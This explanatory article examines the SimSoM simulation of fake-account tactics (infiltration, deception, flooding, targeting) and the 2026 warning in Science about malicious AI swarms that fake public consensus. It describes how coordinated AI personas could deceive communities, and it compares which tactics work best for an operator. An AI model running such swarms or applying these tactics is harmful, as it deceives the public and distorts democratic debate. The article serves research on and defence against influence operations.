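# Simulated swarms of fake accounts and the manipulation of online communities

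## What was reported in February 2026, and who did the research

Governments, political campaigns, companies and fraudsters run social media accounts that pose as ordinary people to spread a story, make an opinion look popular or drown out other opinions. Researchers have long had trouble measuring the effect on online communities, because experiments that fed harmful posts to real people would be unethical and platforms share little data. Some research therefore uses simulated communities. Since about 2023, AI systems that write fluent text have been able to run the fake accounts, and large coordinated groups of these accounts might be able to shift public opinion.

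On 12 February 2026 The Conversation, a nonprofit outlet in which academics write for the public, published *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* by Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics and computer science at Indiana University. Menczer wrote that he and his colleagues had used a model of social media to simulate swarms of fake accounts that tried different tactics on a target community. He called infiltration, which means getting members of the community to follow the fake accounts, "by far the most effective" tactic.

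The editors at The Conversation went further in their summary line, writing that a simulation shows bots "powered by today's AI" can "influence what people believe". The simulation contained no AI, and its simulated users had no beliefs. Menczer's own wording is more careful, but readers could easily mistake one of his arguments for a finding. In his sentence about infiltration, he reports a result. In the next sentence, he argues that swarms that have infiltrated a group create an illusion of broad agreement, an argument he had made with 21 other people in the journal *Science* three weeks earlier.

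### Two publications with one author in common

Bao Tran Truong, Xiaodan Lou, Alessandro Flammini and Menczer, all then at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, built the simulation, called SimSoM. They described it in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* on 29 June 2024.

Menczer dated the study to "last year", which in February 2026 would mean 2025, but his description fits the 2024 paper, so the date looks like a slip. He had introduced SimSoM by name before the 2024 US presidential election, in an article for The Conversation titled *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*. There he compared infiltration with deception (posts designed to be hard to resist) and flooding (posting in bulk), and reported that infiltration did the most harm.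 The January 2026 *Science* paper also cites the 2024 paper for infiltration.

The finding dates from at least July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, when Lou, Flammini and Menczer posted the first version of *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*. It concluded that infiltrating a critical fraction of the network does more damage than posting attention-grabbing content or targeting influential users. The group had added fake accounts to its model for a reason that had little to do with AI. It had used an earlier model, without fake accounts, to explain why true and false news stories on Facebook reached about the same range of popularity, but then found an error in its analysis and retracted that paper. The model could not reproduce the Facebook pattern until the group added fake accounts that only a few people followed.

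*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is a Policy Forum, the format *Science* uses for short pieces on policy. The four-page article contains no new experiment. It appeared on 22 January 2026, about seven months after Schroeder's preprint of the same title (2025). Daniel Thilo Schroeder of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Jonas Kunst of BI Norwegian Business School contributed equally. The other twenty authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and several psychologists who study misinformation. Menczer is the only author who also worked on SimSoM. The authors present the article as a warning about a capability. "We're not predicting outcomes," Kunst said in a University of British Columbia press release, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (UBC Science, 2026).

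Schroeder and colleagues cite SimSoM for the statement that AI agents can map social networks and "infiltrate vulnerable communities with tailored appeals, winning followers". The simulation does not fully support this, because Truong and colleagues chose how likely users were to follow the fake accounts and then measured how much harm the infiltration did. SimSoM therefore cannot show whether AI agents are good at winning followers.

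Two of the *Science* authors work in Germany, Meeyoung Cha at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum and David Garcia at the University of Konstanz. Both institutions publicised the article, but neither press release describes a simulation run by a German team. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* mentions simulations only as a proposed way to stress-test platforms, and the University of Konstanz's *The next generation of disinformation* does not mention them. Truong did the work on SimSoM at Indiana and has since taken a postdoctoral post at SynoSys, a research centre in Dresden.

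### Followers, feeds and fake accounts

On most platforms, users choose which accounts to follow. Following is one-way, so someone who follows the local bakery sees its posts, but the bakery doesn't see theirs unless it follows back. Together, these links form the follower network. A user's feed is the list of posts they see when they open the app. In the simplest case, it contains recent posts and reshares from the accounts they follow, though real platforms also mix in posts from strangers.

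Followers matter so much to a manipulator because a fake account without them has no audience. Each real user who follows the account gets its posts in their feed, and if that user reshares a post, it also reaches people who have never heard of the account.

An inauthentic account poses as an independent person while someone else controls it. For example, a man in an office might invent a grandmother in Ohio who posts about her garden, her church and occasionally the dangers of a vaccine, and run her account along with those of thirty other people he has made up. An anonymous account whose owner speaks for themselves is not inauthentic in this sense. Researchers often call an inauthentic account run by hand a troll. One run by software is a social bot, and one run by a mixture of the two is a cyborg. Truong and colleagues treat the difference as unimportant, and an inauthentic account in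 SimSoM behaves the same way whether a person or software is supposed to be running it.

The obvious weakness of simple social bots is that they repeat themselves. They can avoid this by using a language model, an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text to write its own, including posts and replies. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Bots were already using language models in 2023, when Menczer and his colleagues found a network of more than a thousand Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's output to promote cryptocurrency scams.

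An agent is a language model that someone has set up to act over many steps, whereas a chatbot waits for a question. For example, an agent could open an account on a gardening forum, read it for a week, join a thread about tomato blight, note who was friendly, and go back to those people a month later to raise a different subject. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) defines AI agents as entities that can reason and interact with minimal human supervision.

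The word "agent" has an older meaning in this field than the one used in news about AI. In an agent-based model, an agent is any simulated individual that follows rules written by the researcher, who runs the simulation and measures the overall result. In a traffic model, for example, each simulated driver keeps a certain distance from the car in front and brakes slightly late. When thousands of them share a road, jams form even though no single rule specifies them. SimSoM is an agent-based model, so the "inauthentic agents" that Truong and colleagues write about are simulated accounts that post according to a few fixed probabilities, not AI agents.

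### What counts as an AI swarm

Schroeder and colleagues attribute five properties to a malicious AI swarm. For example, a company that wants to stop a wind farm might deploy a swarm while a town is arguing about the project.

1. The AI-controlled accounts keep persistent identities and memory. The retired teacher who complained about noise in March is still a retired teacher in June, and she remembers who agreed with her.
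2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The teacher worries about noise, a birdwatcher about buzzards, a young father about the price of his house.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people reply. If house prices get more likes than buzzards, more of the accounts start to mention house prices.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight. Somebody at the company chose the goal, and nobody there writes the posts.
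5. They can deploy across platforms, so that the same residents turn up in the town's Facebook group and under articles in the local paper.

Older networks of fake accounts also coordinated, but they relied on repetition, manual schedules and rigid scripts. The new part of the definition is the combination of variety, adaptation and scale.

Other researchers define swarms more narrowly. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Walulya (2026) distinguishes them from campaigns that merely use AI to produce content, and from centrally managed sets of synthetic personas. The second distinction is hard to maintain, because Schroeder and colleagues themselves imagine one adversary with thousands of personas that act locally and synchronise with a central node from time to time. Still, it affects what can be said about current operations. Menczer wrote in February that "these tactics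 are already being deployed", while Walulya wrote in October that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The two statements are compatible, because an operator can use AI to fake agreement among a thousand accounts with a system that doesn't meet all five conditions.

### Social proof and synthetic consensus

Social proof is the tendency to believe or do what many others appear to believe or do. For example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town might choose a full restaurant over an empty one. This is sensible because the diners presumably made up their own minds, so forty of them are a fair amount of evidence about the food.

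Synthetic consensus is a false appearance of wide agreement that coordinated inauthentic accounts produce. People who see it can mistake one controller's decision for the separate judgments of many people. Schroeder and colleagues connect it to the "wisdom of crowds", the observation that the pooled guesses of many people can beat those of experts. Pooling works only if the guesses are independent, and accounts under one controller don't act independently.

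On this view, no single post has to be persuasive, or even false. Menczer points out that fact-checkers can debunk individual claims without dispelling the appearance of widespread agreement. In *AI swarms could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy*, published by City St George's, Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the *Science* article, described a shift from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms. The wind farm's opponents may not need to win the argument about noise if residents conclude that everybody else in town is already against it.

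### From simulated feeds to real opinions

That psychology is reasonable, but SimSoM does not model any of it. Its simulated users see posts and reshare some of them, but never form a view about how many others agree. Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of the posts in users' feeds, and stated that they studied "the capacity to suppress information quality rather than to drive consensus". The two are very different, because people scroll past many posts they do not believe, and someone whose feed fills up with rubbish may learn to ignore it. Drawing conclusions about opinions from a result about feeds requires separate evidence on how people respond to what they see.

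The simulated accounts are also very different from an AI swarm, although Menczer called them "swarms". They share an objective only in that they all post content of the lowest possible quality. They have no memory and no tone to vary, and in the published experiments they do not follow authentic users, so they have nothing to adapt to. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Real AI agents could work out whom to befriend and drop a tactic that was failing, so the simulation may understate what they can do. But it may also overstate it, because no user in SimSoM ever unfollows or blocks a fake account, however much low-quality content it posts.

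## How the simulated platform works

A simulated user in SimSoM can only post or reshare messages, and each message consists of a few numbers. Truong and colleagues published the rules, and their public repository, *SimSoM*, contains the code, data and instructions for rerunning the experiments. They suggest using a computing cluster because the simulations require a lot of memory and processor time.

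The model's central idea, limited attention, is older than the concern with fake accounts. Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012), in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, simulated people who pass ideas around a network but can pay attention to only a few at a time. A few ideas went viral and most vanished, much as on Twitter, although no idea in the simulation was better than any other. The group's next model, in *Limited individual attention and online virality* (2017), added a preference for quality, so that users could tell good posts from bad ones, though not perfectly. The group later retracted that paper. It added fake accounts to the model in the July 2019 preprint, which it revised three times, most recently in December 2023, before the article came out.

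### What a user does at each step

At each time step, an active account posts a new message with probability 0.5. Otherwise it reshares one message from its feed. Either way, the message goes into the feeds of all the account's followers. Truong and colleagues chose 0.5 to match the average ratio of new posts to reshares among English-language tweets.

A user's feed holds the 15 most recent distinct messages that their friends (the accounts they follow) have shared. When a sixteenth message arrives, the oldest drops out, and the user can't reshare it unless a friend shares it again. If two friends share the same message, it takes up one place in the feed and counts as shared twice.

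The number 15 comes from Tumblr. In the supplement to the December 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues describe data on about ten million scrolling sessions in a mobile app, recorded over two weeks in 2016. Scrolling depth was the number of times a user scrolled at least 500 pixels and then stopped for at least a second. The researchers also tried feeds of between 1 and 128 messages and posting probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and describe the results as robust. But they ran those checks on a network without fake accounts, so the checks don't establish whether the manipulation tactics would have the same effects on users who scroll much further.

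To choose which message to reshare, the program multiplies three numbers for each message in the feed and compares the products. The probability of choosing message m is

P(m) = (aₘ × eₘ × rₘ) / (sum of a × e × r over all messages in the feed)

Here a is appeal, a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to the message and stays the same wherever it travels. Engagement, e, is the number of times this particular user's friends have shared the message, so the same message can have an engagement of 7 in one feed and 1 in another. The third number, r, is recency. It depends on the time t since the message first entered the feed:

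r(t) = exp(−0.4 · t^0.4)

A message that has just arrived has a recency of 1, which falls to 0.67 after one step, 0.37 after ten, and 0.08 after a hundred. This curve is a stretched exponential, which drops quickly at first and then has a long tail. An ordinary exponential, exp(−0.4t), would fall to 0.02 after ten steps. Truong and colleagues based the stretched curve on data about how engagement with online news fades.

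### Quality and appeal

Every message also has a quality, q, between 0 and 1, which stands for things like accuracy and originality. Quality does not appear in the resharing formula, so a message with quality 0 spreads as well as one with quality 1 if they have the same appeal, engagement and recency. This is a big change from the 2017 model, in which users could recognise quality at least some of the time. Truong and colleagues describe authentic users as people who intend to share good information, but in the simulation that intention affects only the messages they write themselves.

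For a new message from an authentic account, the program draws quality at random from the distribution

P(q) = C · exp(10q), where C = 10 / (e^10 − 1)

Nearly all messages have a quality close to 1. The average is 0.90, and fewer than one message in a hundred falls below 0.5.

Truong and colleagues fitted the distribution to 110,224 tweets about COVID-19 from 9 to 29 March 2020, each with a link to at least one news source that the rating company NewsGuard had scored for reliability. They used the source's score as the tweet's quality, which is a rough proxy because someone can link to a good newspaper and misrepresent what it reports. Tweets with news links in the first weeks of a pandemic are also not much like the average post. But the main results hardly depend on this distribution, because the researchers report quality only relative to a platform without fake accounts.

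Appeal comes from a different distribution:

P(a) = (1 + α)(1 − a)^α, with α = 4

Most messages have little appeal under this formula. The average is about 0.17, and only one message in 32 has an appeal above 0.5. The researchers had no direct data on appeal, so they chose α = 4, which gave the simulated messages roughly the same pattern of reshares as the COVID-19 tweets, with a few going viral and most spreading very little. They report that any α of 1 or more roughly reproduces this pattern, so 4 is not the only value that fits the data.

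The program draws a post's quality and appeal independently, and there is also some support for this in the tweets. Retweet counts had a weak correlation of −0.13 with NewsGuard scores, so posts that linked to better sources tended to get slightly fewer retweets.

### One feed, by hand

Suppose a user's feed contains only three messages. Message A comes from an authentic account, has average appeal, and has just arrived. Message B also comes from an authentic account, but it is more appealing and two friends have shared it. Message C comes from an inauthentic account and has the highest possible appeal. B and C have both been in the feed for one step.

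| Message | Appeal | Engagement | Recency | Product | Chance of being reshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (authentic) | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 14% |
| B (authentic) | 0.3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 32% |
| C (inauthentic) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 54% |

The products add up to 1.24, and each message's chance is its product divided by that total. If C had an appeal of 0.17, like A, its chance would be only 17%.

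A user can easily pass over a message with an appeal of 1, which Truong and colleagues call "irresistible". The simulation's actual feeds have 15 places. If C shared a feed with fourteen messages like A, the user would choose C for about 22% of reshares. Users reshare something in only half of all steps, so the chance that they reshare C in any given step would be about 11%.

### The real accounts

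To build the authentic part of the network, Truong and colleagues started with Twitter data that Menczer, Flammini and a colleague had collected for an earlier study of misinformation. The data came from a random 10% of public tweets in June 2017 and cover users who shared at least ten links to news sources with a known political leaning, including at least one link to a low-quality source. The earlier study had removed accounts that were probably automated.

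These users are not typical. Ten links in a 10% sample suggests about a hundred links in the month, or more than three a day. Truong and colleagues chose a community that was both active and vulnerable to misinformation because manipulators target such communities. The results describe heavy sharers of political news on Twitter in 2017 and are weak evidence about very different communities, such as hobby groups.

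The original network was too large to simulate quickly, so the researchers reduced it with a method called k-core decomposition. The method deletes every account with fewer than k connections, then any accounts this leaves below k, and repeats until all remaining accounts have at least k. With k = 94, 10,006 accounts remained. This core was much denser than the full network, so the researchers deleted links at random until the average user had as many friends and followers as in the original data. The final network has 1,809,798 follower links, or about 180 friends and 180 followers per user.

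Some of these accounts are hubs with very many followers. Accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others (the correlation is 0.9). The network falls into two clusters, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, with many connections inside each and far fewer between them. Most accounts in the original data had both a partisanship score and a misinformation score, and the researchers kept only those accounts. The partisanship score runs from −1 for the left to +1 for the right and is based on the average leaning of the news sources a user links to. The misinformation score is the fraction of a user's posts that link to low-credibility sources.

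To find out whether hubs and clusters matter, Truong and colleagues also made three shuffled copies of the network. In the first, they rewired the links but left each account with the same number of followers and friends, which kept the hubs and destroyed the clusters. In the second, they moved links only within each cluster, which kept the clusters and destroyed the hubs. In the third, they rewired all the links at random.

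Accounts in the model never unfollow one another. The researchers justify this by citing evidence that people on Twitter are slow to unfollow accounts that spread misinformation.

### The fake accounts and infiltration

Truong and colleagues then add inauthentic accounts equal to 5% of the authentic ones, or about 500. They took the 5% from a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter, and they stress that nobody knows the true number.

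The fake accounts have a small network of their own. The program starts with four that all follow each other and adds the rest one at a time. Each new account follows three others. The first is chosen at random, and each of the other two is equally likely to be an account that the first one follows or another chosen at random. Accounts that already have followers are more likely to gain new ones this way, so the fake network also ends up with hubs and clusters. The fake accounts post and reshare like everyone else, but everything they write has a quality of 0, and they reshare only each other's messages because they follow only each other.

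At this stage, the fake accounts have no authentic followers. The program then goes through every pair of an authentic user and a fake account, and makes the user follow the fake account with probability γ, called infiltration. The researchers tried values of γ from 0.0001 to 0.1, with 0.01 as the default.

Truong and colleagues don't convert γ into numbers of accounts, but it can be done by multiplication. With 500 fake accounts to choose from, the average user follows γ × 500 of them on top of about 180 real accounts, and each fake account gets about γ × 10,006 real followers. When γ is 0.1, that is 50 fake accounts per user and about 1,000 real followers per fake account.

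| γ | Fake accounts that the average user follows | As a share of all accounts the user follows | Real followers of each fake account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.03% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.7% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 22% | 1,000 |

At the top of the range (γ = 0.1), more than a fifth of the accounts that a typical user follows are fake. Each fake account has about 1,000 real followers, while the average real account has about 180. Getting that many followers would be an extraordinary success for whoever was running the fake accounts. Truong and colleagues write that fake accounts can do great damage "by inducing only a small fraction of the community into following them". This is true of each fake account taken separately, since nine users in ten don't follow it, but practically everyone follows dozens of fake accounts. Even at γ = 0.01, more than 99% of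 users follow at least one.

Raising the number of fake accounts has about the same effect in the model as raising γ. An operator with 1,000 accounts at γ = 0.01 does about as much harm as one with 500 accounts at γ = 0.02, because the average user follows ten fake accounts in both cases. The researchers therefore kept the number of fake accounts fixed and varied only γ.

### Deception and flooding

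Deception, φ, is the probability that a message from a fake account has an appeal of 1. Otherwise, the program draws the message's appeal from the same distribution it uses for ordinary users. At φ = 0, the default, fake accounts' messages are no more appealing than ordinary users' messages. At φ = 1, all messages from fake accounts are "irresistible".

The size of this advantage depends on α, which the data did not determine. With α = 4, an irresistible message has six times the appeal of an average authentic one. It would have three times the appeal with α = 1 and twelve times with α = 10. The measured effect of deception therefore depends partly on the value Truong and colleagues chose for α, and they could reasonably have chosen a different one.

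In the published article, the flooding parameter, θ, is the number of times a fake account shares each message. Repeated sharing makes the message appear to have more engagement than it really does. The default is 1, which means no flooding, and the researchers tried values up to 64 because some real accounts post in enormous volumes.

Flooding can take over a single feed. Suppose message C from the example has only average appeal, 0.17, but the fake account has shared it 64 times. Its product is then 0.17 × 64 × 0.67, or about 7.3, and the user's chance of resharing it is 93%, compared with 54% when it was irresistible. But engagement counts only shares by a user's own friends. If the user now reshares C, it will reach their followers with an engagement of 1, unless they also follow an account that has shared it. The boost from flooding therefore mostly stops with the fake account's direct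 followers, while an irresistible message keeps its appeal as it spreads.

The definition of θ changed between the preprint and the article, so a value of 32 in one does not mean the same as 32 in the other. In the December 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues defined θ as the ratio between the exposure of fake accounts' content and the exposure of authentic content, and used values only up to 32. The article's methods section defines θ by the number of shares, but its results section keeps some of the old wording, describing θ = 64 as "64 times more exposure".

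### Targeting

In the standard version, every authentic user is equally likely to follow a fake account. Truong and colleagues also tested five variants in which the fake accounts concentrate on certain people. Each fake account still has the same number of real followers on average, but a user's chance of being one of them is proportional to some feature of that user:

- the number of followers, so that a user with 360 followers is twice as likely to follow a fake account as a user with 180;
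- the misinformation score;
- the strength of the user's partisanship, whether left or right;
- how far the user leans left;
- how far the user leans right.

Truong and colleagues don't explain how they turned a partisanship score that can be negative into a probability, so anyone rebuilding the last two variants will have to look at the code. They ran all five variants with γ = 0.1, because targeting made no significant difference at lower levels of infiltration. The targeting results therefore come from the extreme scenario in which users follow about 50 fake accounts each.

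### When a simulation ends and what it measures

At each time step, the program averages the quality of all the messages in authentic users' feeds. This average fluctuates slightly as messages come and go, so the program smooths it by adding 80% of the previous smoothed value to 20% of the new average. The simulation stops when the smoothed value changes by less than 0.01% from one step to the next, which would be less than 0.00006 for a value of 0.6. For each combination of settings, Truong and colleagues averaged the final values from ten simulations with different random starting points.

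The program also records how each message spreads. Each message starts a reshare cascade, a tree with the original poster at its root and a new branch each time a follower reshares the message. If several of a user's friends have shared the message, the program picks one at random as the source. The program records an exposure cascade too, which includes users who had the message in their feed when they became active, whether or not they reshared it. Most studies of real posts can't measure exposure.

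The main measure is relative quality, which is the average quality in authentic users' feeds divided by its value on the same platform without fake accounts. A relative quality of 1 means the fake accounts had no effect.

Relative quality is roughly the share of messages in real users' feeds that real users wrote, though Truong and colleagues don't spell this out. Quality has no influence on what users reshare, so the authentic messages in people's feeds have an average quality of about 0.9 with or without fake accounts. Messages from fake accounts always have a quality of 0. The overall average is therefore about 0.9 times the share of authentic messages, and dividing by the baseline of 0.9 leaves that share. If relative quality falls to 0.5, fake accounts wrote about half of the messages in real users' feeds, counting those that real friends reshared.

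## What the simulation found, and what it did not measure

Truong and colleagues found that infiltration alone could push relative quality below 0.5, while flooding and deception each left it at around 0.7. But they did not give every tactic the same number of followers, so any comparison between the tactics has to take that difference into account.

| Tactic | Infiltration (γ) | Flooding (θ) | Deception (φ) | Relative quality |
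|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | under 0.5 |
| Flooding | 0.01 | 64 | 0 | under 0.7 |
| Deception | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | about 0.7 |
| Flooding and deception | 0.01 | 64 | 1 | under 0.7 |
| Infiltration and flooding | 0.1 | 64 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Infiltration and deception | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 64 | 1 | 0.3 |

Menczer wrote in 2024 that the combined tactics reduce quality "by 70%", meaning that it falls to 0.3, not to 0.7. Deception alone reduces it to 0.7, a loss of 30%.

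In the December 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues reported the same figures for flooding at θ = 32 as they later reported at θ = 64. The effect may level off at high values of θ, or the change in the definition of θ may have cancelled out the difference.

### Why followers matter so much in the model

At γ = 0.1, fake accounts make up 22% of the accounts that the average user follows. Without flooding, they post as often as real users do, but they write more than half of the messages in users' feeds. Much of the difference comes from real users resharing the fake accounts' posts.

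A rough calculation, which Truong and colleagues do not make, shows how this works. Call the share of fake messages in the average feed f. About 22% of incoming messages come directly from fake accounts. The other 78% come from real accounts, and half of those are reshares. If users reshare fake messages as readily as authentic ones, a fraction f of the reshares are fake, so

f = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × f

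which gives f = 0.36. Resharing therefore raises the fake share from 22% to 36%. The simulated share is higher still, probably in large part because the calculation treats every user as average. Many users follow far fewer than 180 real accounts but just as many fake ones as everyone else.

The same reasoning helps explain why the other two tactics have less effect. Flooding and deception affect only which messages users reshare. Users still write their own posts, which make up half of what real accounts send. At γ = 0.01, fewer than 3% of the accounts that the average user follows are fake. Even if real users reshared nothing but fake messages, roughly half of the average feed would still be authentic.

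Infiltration has no such ceiling, because every fake account a user follows puts its posts directly into that user's feed. The ceiling depends on the assumption that users write a new post half the time, so the gap between the tactics may depend on that assumption too.

### Whether the comparison between tactics is fair

In a February 2026 article syndicated by ArcaMax, Menczer called infiltration "by far the most effective" tactic. That is true for the settings he and his colleagues tried, but it is much less clear whether it is true of the tactics in general.

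The researchers varied infiltration from about one real follower per fake account to about 1,000. They tested flooding and deception on their own with about 100 real followers per fake account. The headline comparison is therefore between fake accounts with 1,000 real followers that use neither tactic and fake accounts with 100 that post irresistible or heavily repeated messages. The tenfold difference in audience would probably affect the result.

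The three settings also have no common scale, so nobody can say whether sharing each message 64 times is a bigger or smaller step than going from 100 followers to 1,000. The natural scale would be the effort and risk each tactic involves, but SimSoM doesn't model effort, and its simulated platform never removes anyone. For 500 fake accounts, moving from γ = 0.01 to γ = 0.1 means persuading real people to click "follow" about 450,000 more times. Flooding might mean changing one number in a script, although accounts that post at very high rates are also easier for a platform to spot.

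An operator with a fixed budget might therefore rank the tactics differently. By the rough calculation above, ordinary fake accounts at γ = 0.01 would fill about 5% of the average feed, though the simulated figure is probably higher, as it was at γ = 0.1. Maximum deception raises the share to about 30% without any extra followers, which looks like very good value if writing appealing posts is much cheaper than winning followers.

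In SimSoM, flooding and deception also depend on infiltration for an audience, so it is a little odd to treat infiltration as a rival to them. At γ = 0, no real user follows a fake account, so the fake accounts are harmless however often they post and however appealing their messages are. On a real platform, fake accounts can also reach strangers through search, replies and recommendations, which SimSoM does not include.

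Part of the finding survives these objections. With flooding and deception both at their maximum, fake accounts with 100 real followers each left relative quality just below 0.7. Accounts with 1,000 followers and no flooding or deception reduced it to below 0.5. Even when every fake message was already as appealing as possible, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut relative quality from about 0.7 to 0.4, so more followers still did a lot of extra damage. That is a good reason for platforms to make it harder for fake accounts to gain followers, but operators, and anyone trying to predict what they will do, can't tell from this result where spending another dollar would do the most harm.

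### The 1% threshold in the early version

Lou, Flammini and Menczer reported a more dramatic result from the early version of the model, in the preprint they first posted in 2019. Quality collapsed abruptly once about 1% of users followed each fake account. That threshold sounds alarming because it suggests that an operator who wins over one person in a hundred can ruin a community.

But that version used a much sparser network. Each of its 10,000 simulated users followed only three real accounts, and there were 1,000 fake ones. At γ = 0.01, the average user therefore also followed ten fake accounts. Since these made up more than three quarters of the accounts the average user followed, and their purpose was to post low-quality content, it is hardly surprising that such content filled the feeds.

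In the 2024 network, users follow about 180 real accounts on average. To reach the same ratio of fake to real, each user would have to follow 600 fake accounts, but only about 500 exist. The 1% threshold was a product of that particular set-up, and there is no reason to expect it on a real platform. The main factor in both versions seems to be how many of the accounts a user follows are fake, which can't be worked out from γ without also knowing how many accounts there are and how many each user follows.

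### Why hubs make a network more vulnerable

Truong and colleagues ran the simulation on the original follower network and on its three shuffled copies. Relative quality was significantly lower in the networks with hubs than in those without. The political clusters made no significant difference, but the researchers had assumed that users in each cluster were equally likely to follow fake accounts, which made the clusters unlikely to have an effect.

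The researchers explain the effect of hubs by noting that accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others. Hubs therefore receive many authentic posts, which compete for the 15 places in each hub's feed and soon drop out. Other users receive fewer authentic posts. But the fake accounts' posts are spread evenly across users, because every user is equally likely to follow a fake account.

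An invented example with two users illustrates how large this effect might be. If both follow 180 real accounts and 50 fake ones, 22% of the accounts each user follows are fake. If instead one is a hub who follows 330 real accounts and the other follows only 30, they still follow 180 real accounts on average. But if each still follows 50 fake ones, fake accounts make up 13% of those the hub follows and 63% of those the other user follows, an average of 38%.

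### Why targeting hubs backfires

In the simulation, targeting the hubs did less total damage than picking followers at random, even though a message that an influential person reshares reaches far more people. The same two users show why. If the 100 links to fake accounts go to them in proportion to their popularity, and each user's popularity is proportional to the number of accounts they follow, the hub follows 92 fake accounts and the other user follows 8.

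| How the fake accounts gain followers | Fake share for the hub | Fake share for the other user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (50 and 50) | 13% | 63% | 38% |
| In proportion to popularity (92 and 8) | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The example counts only the accounts that each user follows and ignores resharing, where a hub's influence should help the operator. Truong and colleagues found that this advantage was not enough. A hub who follows many fake accounts gets a feed full of competing fake messages and can reshare only one at a time. Most other users have few fake messages to reshare.

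Targeting users who often shared misinformation, or users on one side of politics, also did less total harm than random targeting. When the fake accounts concentrated on one political cluster, their messages spread quickly among its tightly connected members, went stale there, and had little effect on the other side.

The results on "total harm" assume that the operators want to affect the whole community, because relative quality is averaged over everyone in it. The targeted users ended up worse off even as that average improved. Targeting would therefore work for a campaign to discourage one party's supporters from voting, even if the other party's supporters saw less low-quality content. Truong and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they write that targeting tends to backfire if the operators want to spread their content across the full community.

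Targeting also made a difference only at high infiltration. Most attackers have limited resources, and Truong and colleagues leave open what such an attacker should do. The study therefore doesn't show that influential people need less protection.

### How far fake messages spread

To find out what makes bad content go viral, Truong and colleagues compared the sizes of reshare cascades, the trees that record who passed a message to whom. Earlier research had found that claims debunked by fact-checkers tended to have larger cascades on Twitter than confirmed ones. One proposed explanation is that false news is more novel, and people like to share new things.

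In the simulation, higher appeal made the fake accounts' cascades larger, but even maximum appeal did not make fake messages as viral as high infiltration did. In the preprint, Truong and colleagues wrote that this result appeared to be at odds with the novelty explanation. In the published article, they called the effect of appeal "in line with" that explanation, but still suggested that novelty may not be the main reason false news spreads.

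The cascade comparison is weak evidence against novelty because the researchers tested appeal and flooding at γ = 0.001, where each fake account has about ten real followers. Even an irresistible message can't spread far if hardly anyone sees it. A fairer test would have shown irresistible and ordinary messages to the same large audience and compared how far each spread.

The paper makes a better point about studies of real cascades, where researchers can try to rule out bots as the cause of false news going viral by deleting every cascade that a bot started. But a bot may also sit in the middle of a chain and pass a real person's false post to hundreds of others. That cascade stays in the data, and the people the bot reached then look like evidence of the story's natural appeal. The simulation can trace these bots because it records every step.

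Roughly ten times as many simulated users saw a message as reshared it. As messages became more popular, exposure grew more slowly than resharing, according to

exposures ∝ (reshares)^ν

with ν = 0.80 for fake accounts' messages and 0.56 for authentic ones. A message with ten times as many reshares would thus have about 6.3 times as many exposures if it came from a fake account, and 3.6 times as many if it came from a real one. These exponents come from cascades of between 10 and 1,000 reshares. They describe how fast exposure grows, so on their own they don't show which kind of message more people saw.

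Truong and colleagues measured the gap between the exponents at γ = 0.01 without flooding or deception, so fake messages were no more appealing than authentic ones, and users in SimSoM pay no attention to quality. The gap must therefore come from where the messages enter the network and who reshares them. Authentic messages start from accounts whose followers are often connected to each other, while a fake account's followers are random users. Reshares of a fake message may so reach more people who have not yet seen it, though the researchers don't test this explanation.

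### What the model leaves out

Truong and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's limits. The first one they list in the preprint is that all authentic users are similar, when in reality some groups share more low-credibility content than others. In the published article, they put more emphasis on the platform's limits. SimSoM has no search or personalised ranking and never recommends posts from strangers.

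The last omission could change the ranking of the tactics. On a platform that fills feeds mainly with recommended posts, a fake account needs fewer followers to be seen, so infiltration should matter less. Flooding might matter more, because thousands of fake shares could lead the recommendation algorithm to treat a post as popular and show it to strangers. Truong and colleagues accept that such feeds could affect the tactics differently.

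They also assume simple contagion, in which each exposure to a message gives the same chance of a reshare. Some ideas and behaviours spread by complex contagion, in which people join in only after they have seen several others do so. Someone might ignore one neighbour's call to boycott a shop but take part when five neighbours have called for it. Under complex contagion, a single fake account would achieve less, but a coordinated group could achieve more because its accounts can pose as several people joining in.

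The follower network never changes during a simulation, so users can't unfollow a fake account they tire of, and fake accounts can't slowly build up an audience. The first omission is reasonable because real people are slow to unfollow, but that doesn't justify the second.

The researchers reply that, despite these limits, the model's predictions are consistent with findings on the virality of low- and high-quality information on Twitter. This is only partly reassuring. They acknowledge that studies disagree about whether false news spreads further than reliable news or about equally far, depending on the definitions used. Raising infiltration or appeal makes fake messages more viral in the model, so the model could probably match either finding. The group's retracted 2017 model had also seemed to match data on the popularity of true and false news.

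In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that existing social media simulators "typically rely on stylised parameter choices" and that researchers rarely check them against the results of real interventions. Some of the team have worked with Truong and Menczer, and the team improved SimSoM rather than discarding it. They fitted a new version to 819,952 Italian-language posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines and used it to study what happens when a platform bans users.

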